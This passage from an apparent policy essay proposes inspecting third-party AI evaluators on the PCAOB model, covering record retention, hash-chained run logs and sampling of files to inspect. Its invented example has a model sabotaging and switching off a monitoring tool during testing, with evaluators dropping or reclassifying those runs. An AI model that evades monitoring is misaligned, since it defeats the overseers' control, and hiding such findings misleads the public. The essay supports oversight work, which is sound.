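An evaluator could come under the bill indirectly, because an IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, which would then have the same obligations as the IVO for that part. If an IVO hired SecureBio to test for biological risks, for instance, SecureBio would have to keep its supporting materials and show them to officials. An IVO could also ask the developer for any private report from a voluntary evaluator and compare it with the public version.

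A simpler solution would be to extend the record-keeping and access clauses to any evaluator whose work a developer cites as evidence of safety. The definition would need care because it could cover university researchers who test public models without the developer's help. They have no privileged access to lose, and the burden of inspection might discourage them.

### What the states have tried

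Virginia considered a bill that came closer to inspection. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have put the state's information technology agency in charge of licensing IVOs. Licence fees would have paid for audits of the IVOs. Each IVO would have kept "all documentation relating to its assessment" for ten years, which covers discarded runs much more clearly than "materials supporting the report" does. An advisory council, whose members could not have worked for AI companies or owned shares in them, would have helped with the audits.

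The bill did not specify what an audit of an IVO would involve, and it required annual reports of mainly aggregated results. In the end Virginia only told a state commission to study the IVO model, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. A California bill that would have given certified developers such protection failed.

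The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits, and would probably displace the Illinois requirement. A state law that placed duties only on evaluators might survive, but the courts would have to decide.

### Four possible inspectors

A government agency could inspect evaluators directly, or Congress could create a nonprofit like the PCAOB to do so. An accreditation body, which checks laboratories against a technical standard and certifies those that pass, could inspect them. Evaluators could also agree to review one another. None of these arrangements exists for AI evaluators, so the entries below are judgements based on how similar bodies work.

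| | Government agency | PCAOB-style nonprofit | Accreditation body | Peer review by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Taxes or licence fees | Compulsory levy on developers | Fees from evaluators | Evaluators' budgets or grants |
| Expertise | Some, but pay is low | Could pay more than the civil service | Strong on procedure, weaker on AI | Strongest |
| Security clearance | Easiest to arrange | Needs government sponsorship | Needs government sponsorship | Only staff who already have it |
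| Independence from industry | Good if funding is secure | Good if the levy is compulsory and outsiders control the board | Moderate, since those it checks pay it | Weak |
| Independence from government | Weak | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Reach across borders | Limited without agreements | Could refuse to register evaluators that withhold files | Good, through mutual recognition | Wherever the parties sign |

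The US government already has a body with relevant skills, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its agreements with developers are voluntary, the law does not set out its responsibilities, and it has less money than its British counterpart. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

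The White House has since become more involved in the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Citing The Information, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an under secretary in the same department to oversee IVOs, so the White House could put similar pressure on that official.

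A nonprofit would be more independent, especially if its board members served fixed terms and its money did not depend on an annual vote. It would also be expensive for such a small field. Employing 20 people at $400,000 each, for example, would cost $8 million a year. Evaluators, several of them nonprofits, could hardly afford this. If four developers shared the bill, each would pay $2 million, about 0.12 per cent of annual revenue for a company only just large enough to need an IVO. A compulsory levy on developers is therefore the obvious source of money, as long as they cannot reduce it after a critical inspection. The PCAOB similarly gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies.

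Accreditation is cheaper and works better across borders. Laboratory accreditors in many countries already recognise one another's certificates, which would suit a field where a British evaluator may test an American model. But accreditors mainly check whether a laboratory is competent and follows sound procedures. Although they may sample old test records, they do not usually check whether a particular report left something out. An accreditor could decide who may work as an evaluator, while another body inspects the files.

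Any US inspector will have difficulty inspecting evaluators abroad. Congress gained access to foreign audit files by threatening to ban trading in the audited companies' shares. A similar rule for AI could bar developers from citing an evaluator that refused inspection. The rule would affect foreign evaluators without giving US officials power abroad, but it would fail where another government forbade the evaluator to hand over its records.

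Security is another obstacle. Testing whether a model can help someone build nuclear or biological weapons may produce transcripts that only people with a security clearance may read, and the public most needs someone to check the most dangerous results. The inspecting body would need a few cleared staff and a secure place to read the transcripts. A government agency could provide both, perhaps by lending them to a nonprofit.

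On balance, a nonprofit with legal powers would be the best inspector, because it could demand records while keeping some distance from both developers and the White House. The case for it is weaker while there are fewer than ten evaluators to inspect. A small independent unit attached to an existing regulator might be enough for the first few years, provided it ran no model evaluations itself.

### Who would inspect the government's own evaluators

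CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can also leave out findings, though their motive would be different. A government may want to protect a domestic company, avoid a quarrel with an ally or hide what it knows about a weapon. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports of its model reviews while the administration carried out an executive order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If an evaluator publishes no report, an inspector has nothing to compare with the working papers, but could still establish which evaluations took place and report their results to someone outside the agency.

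The FRONTIER Act would not help with inspecting the Commerce Department's own testing centre, because the Act's duties fall on developers and IVOs. A body under the department could hardly judge the centre either. The GAO is a more natural choice, since it answers to Congress and already examines federal agencies' records. It would need AI specialists and staff with security clearances, and it could give congressional committees a classified report when it could not publish its findings.

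Another precedent is government auditing, where US federal standards require audit organisations to undergo an outside peer review at least every three years. Teams from other countries' audit offices have reviewed the US Government Accountability Office. The American and British testing bodies could review each other's files in the same way, but a legislature would still need its own access to them because allies may be reluctant to embarrass each other.

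### Should developers choose their assessors?

Under the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO. The AI Frontiers essay calls this a key design flaw, since an IVO that wants to be hired again has a financial reason to be lenient. The essay would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money, so it has a reason to examine the developer properly.

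Fathom, which supports IVOs, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that officials cannot keep up with the technology, that industry cannot be trusted to grade itself, and that licensed experts should compete to do the checking. But because developers buy the service, competition pushes IVOs to please developers, and licensing has to counter that pressure. The FRONTIER Act puts an IVO's licence at risk if it approves a dangerous model, but it also removes much of the financial risk by protecting IVOs from lawsuits.

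CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or whether the controls they claim to have exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, without ever developing a way to verify customers' security. This argument mainly concerns businesses that use AI, and a law could give the insurers of a few large developers much better access. Even with that access, an insurer can lose no more than its policy limit or its capital, and the harm from a catastrophe could exceed both.

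Insurance would not be a substitute for inspection when findings are omitted. An insurer would want to know about all six sabotaged runs and might raise the developer's premium because of them, but it would have no reason to tell the public.

Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the PCAOB inspects the audits. An AI oversight body could go further by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fund, like the one in the trial of environmental checks that Raji and colleagues cite. That would remove the incentive to please a paying client. Developers would still control access to their models unless the law required them to grant it.

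### Voluntary inspection by contract

Evaluators could arrange inspections by contract without waiting for legislation. Before testing starts, an evaluator and a developer could agree that a named outside reviewer may see whatever the evaluator sees, under the same confidentiality rules. Without such a clause, an evaluator that showed its files to a reviewer could breach its contract. The evaluator would then sign a second agreement letting the reviewer choose which evaluations to examine, interview staff and publish a conclusion that neither the evaluator nor the developer could veto.

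The reviewer could come from another evaluator, a university or an accounting firm with AI specialists. The AI Evaluator Forum could keep a list of reviewers and make participation a condition of membership. Accounting firms used to review one another before Congress created the PCAOB, which gave them a reason to be lenient with firms that might later review them. This problem would be worse among AI evaluators because there are so few. If Apollo Research reviewed METR one year, METR might review Apollo the next. Reviewers from outside the field would reduce this problem but would take longer to understand the transcripts.

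Developers would need a reason to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, expects large business customers to demand audits before they buy AI models, and that insurers or investors could also require audits. Any of these groups could also require the evaluator to open its files to review. AVERI has an interest in the growth of this market. Its funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

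A contract would give the reviewer less power than a statute. The reviewer has no power over an evaluator that never signed, and if an evaluator withholds a file, the reviewer can only sue, resign or complain in public. A court in a later lawsuit might order the reviewer to hand over its notes, which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act prevents for PCAOB inspections. A developer could refuse to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome result. The contract should therefore let the reviewer announce that a review has begun, and later that someone has ended it early or refused access. Otherwise the public might not learn that an inspection was cancelled, just as it might not learn that a company had left METR's pilot.

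## Which records an AI evaluator would have to keep

A statutory or contractual right to inspect is useful only if the evaluator has kept records that would show an omission. US accounting rules require auditors to keep evidence against their conclusions as well as evidence for them, and prohibit them from removing anything from the file after a fixed date. AI evaluators could adopt similar rules, but some would need to be stricter because software generates most of the evaluators' evidence and staff may never read all of it.

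### What auditors must keep

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard on audit documentation, requires auditors to record what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also include any information they found on a significant issue that is "inconsistent with or contradicts the auditor's final conclusions". An auditor who finds a $3 million error in a significant account but decides it is too small to matter must record both the error and the decision. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. All significant findings go into one summary, the engagement completion document, which can refer to other papers for details.

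The auditor must finish the work before allowing the client to use the report, and then has 14 days to assemble the complete file. After that, staff can add papers if they give the date, the preparer's name and the reason, but documentation "must not be deleted or discarded". The firm keeps the file for seven years. If it never issues a report, both periods run from the end of the fieldwork or from the day the engagement stopped. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have applied to METR's records on any company that joined its pilot and then withdrew.

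The PCAOB recently cut the limit from 45 days to 14, according to the Federal Register (2024), which leaves less time for anyone to tidy a file before inspectors ask for it. The 14-day limit applied first to firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it now covers every firm's audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB has amended parts of the standard, effective 15 December 2026, but did not change these deadlines. Its current agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists no project to change them. In September the PCAOB (2026) shortened one retention period from seven years to five, but only for records of a firm's quality-control system.

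The SEC has a wider rule, Rule 2-06, which took effect in 2003. Besides the working papers, it covers correspondence, memoranda and other records connected with the audit that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. Auditors must keep these for seven years too. The current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations expressly includes information "relating to a significant matter, that is inconsistent with the auditor's final conclusions".

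The SEC first proposed that auditors keep anything that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions. According to the SEC's release adopting the rule, *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews*, an association of state accounting regulators supported the phrase because state lawyers working with those regulators often complained of receiving only the documents that supported the final report. Accounting firms objected that they might have to keep every typing error and passing remark. The SEC then narrowed the rule to significant matters.

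Under the release, auditors can generally discard a superseded draft, or notes on it that reflect preliminary thinking. They must keep either if it contains information on a significant matter that conflicts with the final conclusion, or if it documents how colleagues resolved a difference of professional judgement.

AI evaluators could not copy these rules word for word. AS 1215 covers only contradictory information that the auditor "has identified", so it would not cover contradictory information in transcripts that nobody reads. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, which explains the original version of the standard, also lets auditors leave out information that at first seemed contradictory if they resolved the conflict by obtaining complete and correct information.

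In the invented case of the monitoring tool, the evaluator could argue under the accounting wording that the five uncounted instances of sabotage did not belong in the file. Perhaps nobody read the two crashed runs, and the scorers had explained the other three away. The simplest remedy is to make evaluators keep every run they start, whatever they think of it.

### The records an AI evaluation would need

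The table translates the audit requirements into records that an AI evaluator could keep. The last column describes widely used evaluation software.

| Record | What it should contain | Closest accounting requirement | Does common software save it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agreement, test plan, later changes and who asked for them | Audit plans; copies or extracts of significant contracts | No |
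| Run log | Number, times, purpose and outcome of every run started | Identification of the items tested | Partly |
| Transcripts | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and any available reasoning text | Evidence obtained | Yes |
| Model and settings | Version, safeguards, tools, limits on time and tokens | Nature and extent of the procedures | Mostly |
| Scoring | Code, AI judge's instructions and output, human scores, every change | Results, and who produced and reviewed them | Automated scores, but often not later human changes |
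| Exclusions | Run number, reason, date and who decided | Contradictory information and its resolution | No |
| List of findings | Every significant result, including any left out of the report | Engagement completion document | No |
| Drafts | Each version sent outside the team, and the published text | Drafts containing contradictory information | No |
| Developer comments | Each comment, the evaluator's response and any resulting edit | Correspondence containing opinions or analyses | No |

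The scope record should include requests that failed. If the developer refused access to an earlier version of the model, or cut the testing from four weeks to two, the file should contain both the request and the answer. Otherwise an inspector cannot distinguish a test that the developer blocked from one that nobody thought of.

Staff should record the purpose of each run before it starts. Evaluators make trial runs to find bugs and to learn how to get the best performance from a model, and they reasonably leave these out of the final figures. But if staff could label a run after seeing its result, they could exclude an unwelcome result by calling the run debugging.

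An evaluator's software can record only the model name it receives. That name may not identify the exact version tested, because a developer may change a model without changing the name that outsiders see. The developer could supply a written identifier for the exact version, which an inspector could later compare with the developer's own records.

For scoring, the file should contain both the original and final scores. In the monitoring case, it would show that each of the three reclassified runs was changed from "sabotage" to "misread instructions", and record who made the change, when and why. An inspector might agree with all three changes, but would know that they had been made.

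A workable rule would require evaluators to keep each draft of a report that leaves the team, whether it goes to the developer, an outside reviewer or the evaluator's own management, but not every automatically saved version. Evaluators should keep the developer's comments together with their own answers. For example, if the developer objects that a paragraph reveals how the monitoring works, the evaluator might answer "removed the technical description, kept the number of incidents".

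Some AI evaluators will rely on specialists for part of their work. Under AS 1215, before the lead accounting firm releases its report, it must obtain sufficient information about other auditors' significant findings that contradict the final conclusions. An AI evaluator that commissions biological tests from another organisation should likewise obtain the adverse results, not just a summary.

### What current guidance asks for

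The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued its *Best Practice* for automated evaluations in 2026. The document advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its test environment. If a second AI model scored the answers, they should keep its logs too. They should also record the model version, the company that supplied it, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, along with which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones.

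The document recommends software such as Inspect and Moonshot, which sends prompts to the model, handles errors and logs results. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, saves the messages, tool calls, scores, settings and times, along with the model's name and the version of the code. An evaluator that uses Inspect and keeps all its logs already has much of what an inspector would want. But if somebody later leaves a run out of a spreadsheet, the software can record the reason only if that person enters it.

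However, the network's guidance sets no retention period and does not call for keeping successive drafts of a report or the developer's comments. It is largely about capabilities. Tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, as in the monitoring case, are outside its scope.

One of its statistical recommendations also shows why inspectors would need to see trial runs. It recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and take the reported result from a separate set that they did not look at while adjusting. With 200 tasks, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final result. If the model did something alarming in one of the 150 tuning tasks, the evaluator would be right to leave that task out of the final percentage. But the evaluator might also leave the incident out of the report, and records of the final runs would not show it.

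In May 2026, OpenAI published guidance called *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what the playbook asks evaluations to disclose: the system tested, its tools and surrounding test software, the methods used to bring out its capabilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Readers can use these disclosures to judge whether a test was suitable, but an inspector would need the underlying logs to verify them.

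The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum terms for an engagement, covering independence, access and transparency. A clause on records would fit naturally there, because before testing starts, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to keep them. The closest model for recording developer comments is the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which calls for evaluators to document them.

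All of this takes time, and the network does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. For inspection, the run log, the transcripts and the reasons for exclusions deserve priority. Software can produce the first two at almost no cost, and a reason for excluding a run need only be one sentence.

### Showing that nothing is missing

A file can look complete after somebody has removed the awkward parts. Accounting firms have altered papers before an inspection, and digital logs are easier to change without detection. Evaluators can make such changes detectable by numbering runs in sequence, recording a cryptographic hash of the log, and comparing the log with the developer's usage records.

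A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. The evaluator can link the runs together by including the previous run's code in each calculation:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, tₙ, Tₙ)

Here H is the hash function, n is the run's number, tₙ is its start time and Tₙ is its transcript. The code for run 45 therefore also depends on everything in runs 1 to 44. Each evening the evaluator sends the latest number and code to a third party, such as the oversight body or a commercial time-stamping service. The third party learns how many runs there have been but cannot read the transcripts.

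Suppose an evaluator carries out five runs one afternoon and later deletes run 43, in which the model switched off the monitoring tool.

| Run | Start | Tokens in the developer's usage records | Transcript in the evaluator's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 14:02 | 210,000 | Yes |
| 42 | 14:09 | 190,000 | Yes |
| 43 | 14:17 | 300,000 | Deleted |
| 44 | 14:31 | 200,000 | Yes |
| 45 | 14:40 | 220,000 | Yes |

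If the evaluator removes run 43 and does nothing else, the numbers jump from 42 to 44. It could renumber the last two runs and recalculate their codes, which would make its log look consistent. But the log would then end at run 44, while the third party has a record of run 45 and a different code.

The evaluator could avoid this by deleting the run before it sends anything to the third party that evening. Only the developer's records would then reveal the deletion. Those records show 1,120,000 tokens for the afternoon, but the remaining transcripts account for only 820,000. They also show that the missing 300,000 belong to a session that began at 14:17.

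In real evaluations, many runs take place at the same time, so the log should have one entry when a run starts and another when it ends. A run that someone stops halfway will then still appear. The evaluator should also use a separate account for each engagement so that the developer's totals don't include unrelated work. Even an honest evaluator's file will have gaps, because servers fail and disks fill up. The evaluator should note the cause of each gap at the time, and an inspector can check whether the gaps are concentrated in tests with unwelcome results.

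A gap shows that a run is missing but not what happened in it. The developer might still have the text, but evaluators often have good reason to want it deleted, because the developer could train its next model on the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and developers need privacy, and that current arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. As a compromise, the developer could delete the text but keep the time, the number of tokens and a hash of each output. An inspector could use these to detect missing runs and verify the surviving transcripts, but not to recover the contents of run 43.

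The developer's usage records don't help if the evaluator runs a freely downloadable model itself, although a cloud provider's bills may be a partial substitute. They also don't help if the developer wants a finding to disappear and alters its records to match the evaluator's. If the developer sent its own daily totals to the third party, the two organisations would have to agree on a deletion before the end of the day, when they might not yet know which results mattered.

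### Storage, dangerous content and developers' premises

Text is cheap to store. A run of a million tokens takes up roughly 4 megabytes, so 10,000 such runs would need about 40 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them for seven years would cost about $67. Copies of the virtual computers in which AI agents work would cost much more. If each of the 10,000 runs left a 20-gigabyte copy, keeping the copies for seven years would cost about $336,000. Evaluators could keep full copies for significant findings and a random sample of the other runs. For the rest, they could keep the instructions for rebuilding the test environment instead of a copy.

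When the SEC adopted its rule, it expected electronic storage to add little to auditors' costs, but noted that firms might have to maintain access to outdated technology. AI evaluators will have the same trouble with old log formats. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time an inspector arrives, leaving the transcripts as the only evidence of how it behaved.

Some transcripts contain dangerous information. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours transparency by default but advises evaluators not to publish material that would help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or get round a model's safeguards. It suggests that they may share more with trusted recipients, including independent oversight bodies, under appropriate controls. An evaluator could keep dangerous transcripts in restricted storage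 and list them in the ordinary run log by number, hash and general subject. Any inspector could then see that the transcripts existed, and cleared staff could read them.

In extreme cases, seven years may be too long to keep a full transcript. If a model produced a workable recipe for a biological weapon, the safest course might be to delete the recipe and keep the rest. A second cleared person should first confirm in writing what the passage contained and how the evaluator had scored it. The shortened transcript would no longer match its original hash, so the evaluator would have to lodge a new hash with a dated explanation.

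An evaluator that works inside a developer may not possess the evidence. METR's team at Anthropic, which has employee-like access, probably faces this problem more often than a team that tests a model from its own office. Accountants had a similar concern about Rule 2-06. One large firm told the SEC that its document retention costs of about $4.5 million would double if it had to keep all the financial data it received from clients. The SEC replied that auditors need not copy everything they read on a client's premises.

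AS 1215 requires auditors to identify the documents they inspected, for example by cheque number, so that someone else can find them. AI evaluators could likewise list the internal transcripts they read, with a hash of each one. They should be able to take away at least this list, even where a law lets the developer restrict note-taking.

The list is useful only if the developer still has the transcripts. The SEC decided not to make companies keep everything their auditors had examined, after an accounting firm and a company said such a requirement would be impractical. Requiring AI developers to keep what evaluators examined seems better, because a developer may delete test transcripts within weeks, whereas companies usually keep invoices for tax and other reasons. The contract should require the developer to keep every item on the list for as long as the evaluator keeps its file, and to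 show the items to an inspector.

If the evaluator works on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read its notes and early drafts. The developer could then start arguing with a conclusion before the evaluator has reached it, and the record of formal comments would not show this. The evaluator should therefore keep its analysis on its own systems wherever security permits.

### Would evaluators write less down?

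People who expect an inspector to read their messages may stop writing candid ones. Accountants raised this worry about Rule 2-06, and one commenter told the SEC that the "cast doubt" wording might deter auditors from asking legitimate questions. At an AI evaluator, a researcher alarmed by a result might mention it to a colleague over lunch instead of in the team's chat, so the file would contain no record of disagreement.

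In 2003 the PCAOB proposed a rule, adapted from California law, under which regulators would presume that an auditor had not done any work it had not documented, unless the auditor could show otherwise. The PCAOB dropped the presumption after commenters raised fears about its effect on lawsuits. However, it kept an unconditional duty to document the work, and a deficiency in documentation is itself a departure from its standards. If it appears from the file that an auditor may have skipped a procedure, the auditor needs persuasive evidence to the contrary, and "oral explanation alone" does not count.

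The same approach should work well for AI evaluators' tests and formal decisions. If the plan lists twelve tests and the file contains results for eleven, the inspector can record a deficiency without proving that anyone hid the twelfth. The approach works much less well for doubts and suspicions, because no rule can specify which concerns a researcher should have put in writing.

The PCAOB does not require auditors to document every conversation or interim conclusion. Rules for AI evaluators could also exempt informal discussion and rely mainly on records that software creates automatically, such as run logs, which staff cannot make less informative by choosing their words carefully. Staff would have to write a record only when they excluded a run, changed a score, answered a developer's comment or disagreed with the final conclusion.

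Some of the caution comes from fear of lawsuits rather than inspectors. One accounting firm estimated that the SEC's proposed rule would raise annual audit costs by at least 5 per cent, and perhaps by 15 to 20 per cent, because of legal disclosure and damages. The SEC called the estimate speculative. Keeping an inspector's copies confidential would only partly ease this fear, since a court could still order the evaluator to hand over the originals.

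An evaluator could also take a developer's objections by telephone and write nothing down. A rule could require a dated note of any conversation that changes a draft. If a paragraph then disappeared between drafts and the file had no such note, an inspector could record a deficiency without knowing who had said what.

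## How to choose which evaluations to inspect, and when

Good records help only if inspectors choose the right files to review. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) reports that the PCAOB reviews as low a share as 2 per cent of a year's audits at the US firms it inspects annually. AI evaluators carry out far fewer engagements than accounting firms do, so an oversight body could inspect a much larger share of them, perhaps all.

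### Risk-based and random selection

The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because it thinks a serious error in the accounts is especially likely. The risk factors in its *Basics of Inspections* include economic trends, changes in a company's market value, the partner in charge and earlier inspection results. Inspectors choose other audits at random, so that firms cannot assume any audit is safe from inspection. A separate "target team" looks at particular topics, which in 2025 included audit work that firms had sent to offshore service centres.

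The PCAOB inspected 64 Deloitte audits in 2025, choosing 48 by risk, 12 at random and 4 through the target team. All three audits in Part I.A, the category for unsupported opinions, were among those chosen by risk. Two years earlier, 21 per cent of the audits chosen by risk were in Part I.A (9 of 42), the same rate as for the other two methods combined (3 of 14).

Risk-based selection suits an inspector who wants to find problems in limited time. It cannot show how common the problems are, because the inspector has looked where they seemed likely. Only a random sample allows such an estimate, and a small sample gives a rough one. None of Deloitte's 12 randomly selected audits appeared in Part I.A. But if one in five of the firm's audits had been deficient, a random sample of 12 would still have contained no deficient audits about 7 per cent of the time.

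The finance magazine CFO reported that Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, described a project to estimate each large firm's overall deficiency rate from randomly selected audits. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* reports that about 20 per cent of inspected audits were selected at random until 2019, and nearly 40 per cent in 2021 and 2022. At Deloitte in 2025, the share was 19 per cent.

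The selection method also affects how to read a trend. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the share of the four largest accounting firms' inspected audits listed in Part I.A fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a single year. The essay expresses doubt that better auditing explains the whole fall, and suggests that Congress ask whether the PCAOB changed how it selects audits. When inspectors choose most files by risk, a shift toward easier files can lower the rate even if the firms' work stays the same.

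### When auditors can guess the selection

Outsiders can partly predict which audits the PCAOB will inspect. Daniel Aobdia and three co-authors used the SEC's web logs from 2007 to 2016 to see which companies' filings PCAOB staff had opened (*Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*). George Mason University reports that staff looked more at companies that had changed auditor, especially those that had moved from one of the four largest firms to a smaller one. The departure of a chief financial officer also drew attention, but a chief executive's did not. A model using only public data came close to reproducing the pattern of searches.

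Predictable selection has some benefits. Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, found that auditors worked harder on clients the PCAOB was likely to choose, and that those clients were less likely to restate their accounts later. But when staff were scarce, auditors neglected clients that were less likely to be inspected. *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior* reports an experiment in which inspections increased effort only on higher-risk clients and led to worse decisions on lower-risk ones.

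Accounting firms also inspect their own audits. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, found that partners could predict which of their audits the firm would review, and that their teams concentrated their effort on those audits. An AI evaluator could do the same, preparing one file carefully for the inspector and taking less care with the others. KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of audits to inspect from former PCAOB employees. Random selection makes guessing harder, but an oversight body would still have to keep its list secret.

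The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). An oversight body could likewise ask AI evaluators which evaluations had been difficult. It should not rely on the answers, because an evaluator that had hidden a finding would be unlikely to name that evaluation.

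### Warning signs in an AI evaluation

Nobody appears to have tested which signs predict an omitted finding in an AI evaluation. The signs below are suggestions, some adapted from accounting.

| Sign | Possible problem | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The scope narrows midway | An early result alarmed the developer | The test software failed |
| Months pass between draft and publication | The two sides are negotiating over the wording | The developer is fixing a security flaw first |
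| One side ends the contract early | The developer disliked what the evaluator was finding | The developer cancelled the model |
| The developer comments heavily on the draft | The evaluator came under pressure | The draft contained many mistakes |
| The evaluator discards many runs | Some contained unwelcome results | The test environment kept crashing |
| The developer changes evaluator after a critical report | It wants a more lenient one | It needs different expertise |
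| The lead researcher leaves midway | The team disagreed about a finding | The researcher found another job |
| Someone sends a confidential tip | A colleague knows of a missing result | The sender misunderstood a decision |

To spot most of these signs, the oversight body would need a short form from the evaluator at the end of each engagement. The form would give the main dates, any changes of scope, the number of runs started and discarded, and the number of developer comments. A specific, credible tip should be enough to start an inspection, because the sender may know exactly which result is missing. The other signs are weak on their own, and to learn which are useful, inspectors would have to compare files chosen by risk with files chosen at random.

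The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), requires the PCAOB to choose audits done by various offices and staff. A similar rule for AI would require inspectors to look at every evaluator's work from time to time, even if that evaluator's engagements never show a warning sign.

### Engagements that end without a report

PCAOB inspectors choose from completed audits. This works in accounting because listed companies have to publish audited accounts every year, so investors would notice a missing audit report. Most AI evaluations have no such deadline, and an evaluator that never publishes its report withholds all of its findings.

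Suppose that 10 of a year's 40 engagements ended without a public report, and that the only two with suppressed findings were among those 10. Inspectors who chose only from the 30 engagements with public reports would find neither, even if they read all 30 files.

The oversight body therefore needs a list of engagements that does not depend on publication. Evaluators could register each engagement when they sign the agreement, before anyone knows the results. Developers could separately report which outside evaluators they had given access to, and inspectors could ask about any engagement that appeared on only one list. If a company withdrew from a pilot like METR's, the oversight body would know even if the public did not.

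If an engagement was never published, inspectors have no report to compare with the working papers, but they can ask who decided not to publish, when, and what the team had found by then. There will often be an innocent reason, such as that the developer commissioned a private test of an early version it never intended to release. A decision to cancel the report two days after the evaluator described an alarming result would need more explanation.

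### The chance of finding an affected file

Let N be the number of engagements in a year, k the number with an omitted or softened finding, and n the number that inspectors choose at random. The chance of choosing at least one affected engagement is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every chosen file is unaffected.

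The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows how many AI evaluations are affected. If 2 of 40 engagements are affected and inspectors choose 10 at random, the chance that they miss both is (30 × 29) / (40 × 39), or 0.558. They therefore have about a 44 per cent chance of opening at least one affected file.

They may also open the file and miss the problem. Suppose they recognise an affected file 60 per cent of the time. Their ten files will include exactly one affected file with a probability of 0.385, and both with a probability of 0.058. If they have both, the chance of recognising at least one is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. The overall chance of detection is

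0.385 × 0.6 + 0.058 × 0.84 ≈ 0.28

| Files inspected out of 40 | Chance of opening an affected file | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 28% |
| 20 | 76% | 51% |
| 30 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 | 100% | 84% |

In this example, it is better to inspect more files than to inspect a few perfectly. Inspectors who never missed anything would find a problem 44 per cent of the time if they opened ten files, while ordinary inspectors would find one 51 per cent of the time if they opened 20.

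The figure of 84 per cent assumes that the inspectors' chances of missing each problem are unrelated. If both evaluators hid a finding in the same way, inspectors who did not know to look for it would probably miss both. The chance of detection would then be closer to 60 per cent.

Good warning signs could make ten inspections much more effective. Suppose eight of the 40 engagements show such signs, and inspectors open all eight plus two of the others at random. The chance of detection rises from 28 to just over 60 per cent if one of the affected files is among the eight, but drops to 7 per cent if neither is. Until someone has tested the signs, an oversight body that can do only ten inspections should probably choose about half of them at random.

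### Deterrence

The prospect of inspection may also discourage evaluators from dropping findings. In the simplest economic model, someone breaks a rule when the expected gain is greater than the chance of detection times the penalty. An evaluator deciding whether to drop a finding would consider the chance that inspectors detect the problem in its own file. If inspectors choose 10 of 40 files at random and recognise 60 per cent of the problems in the files they inspect, that chance is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. If they inspect all 40, it is 60 per cent.

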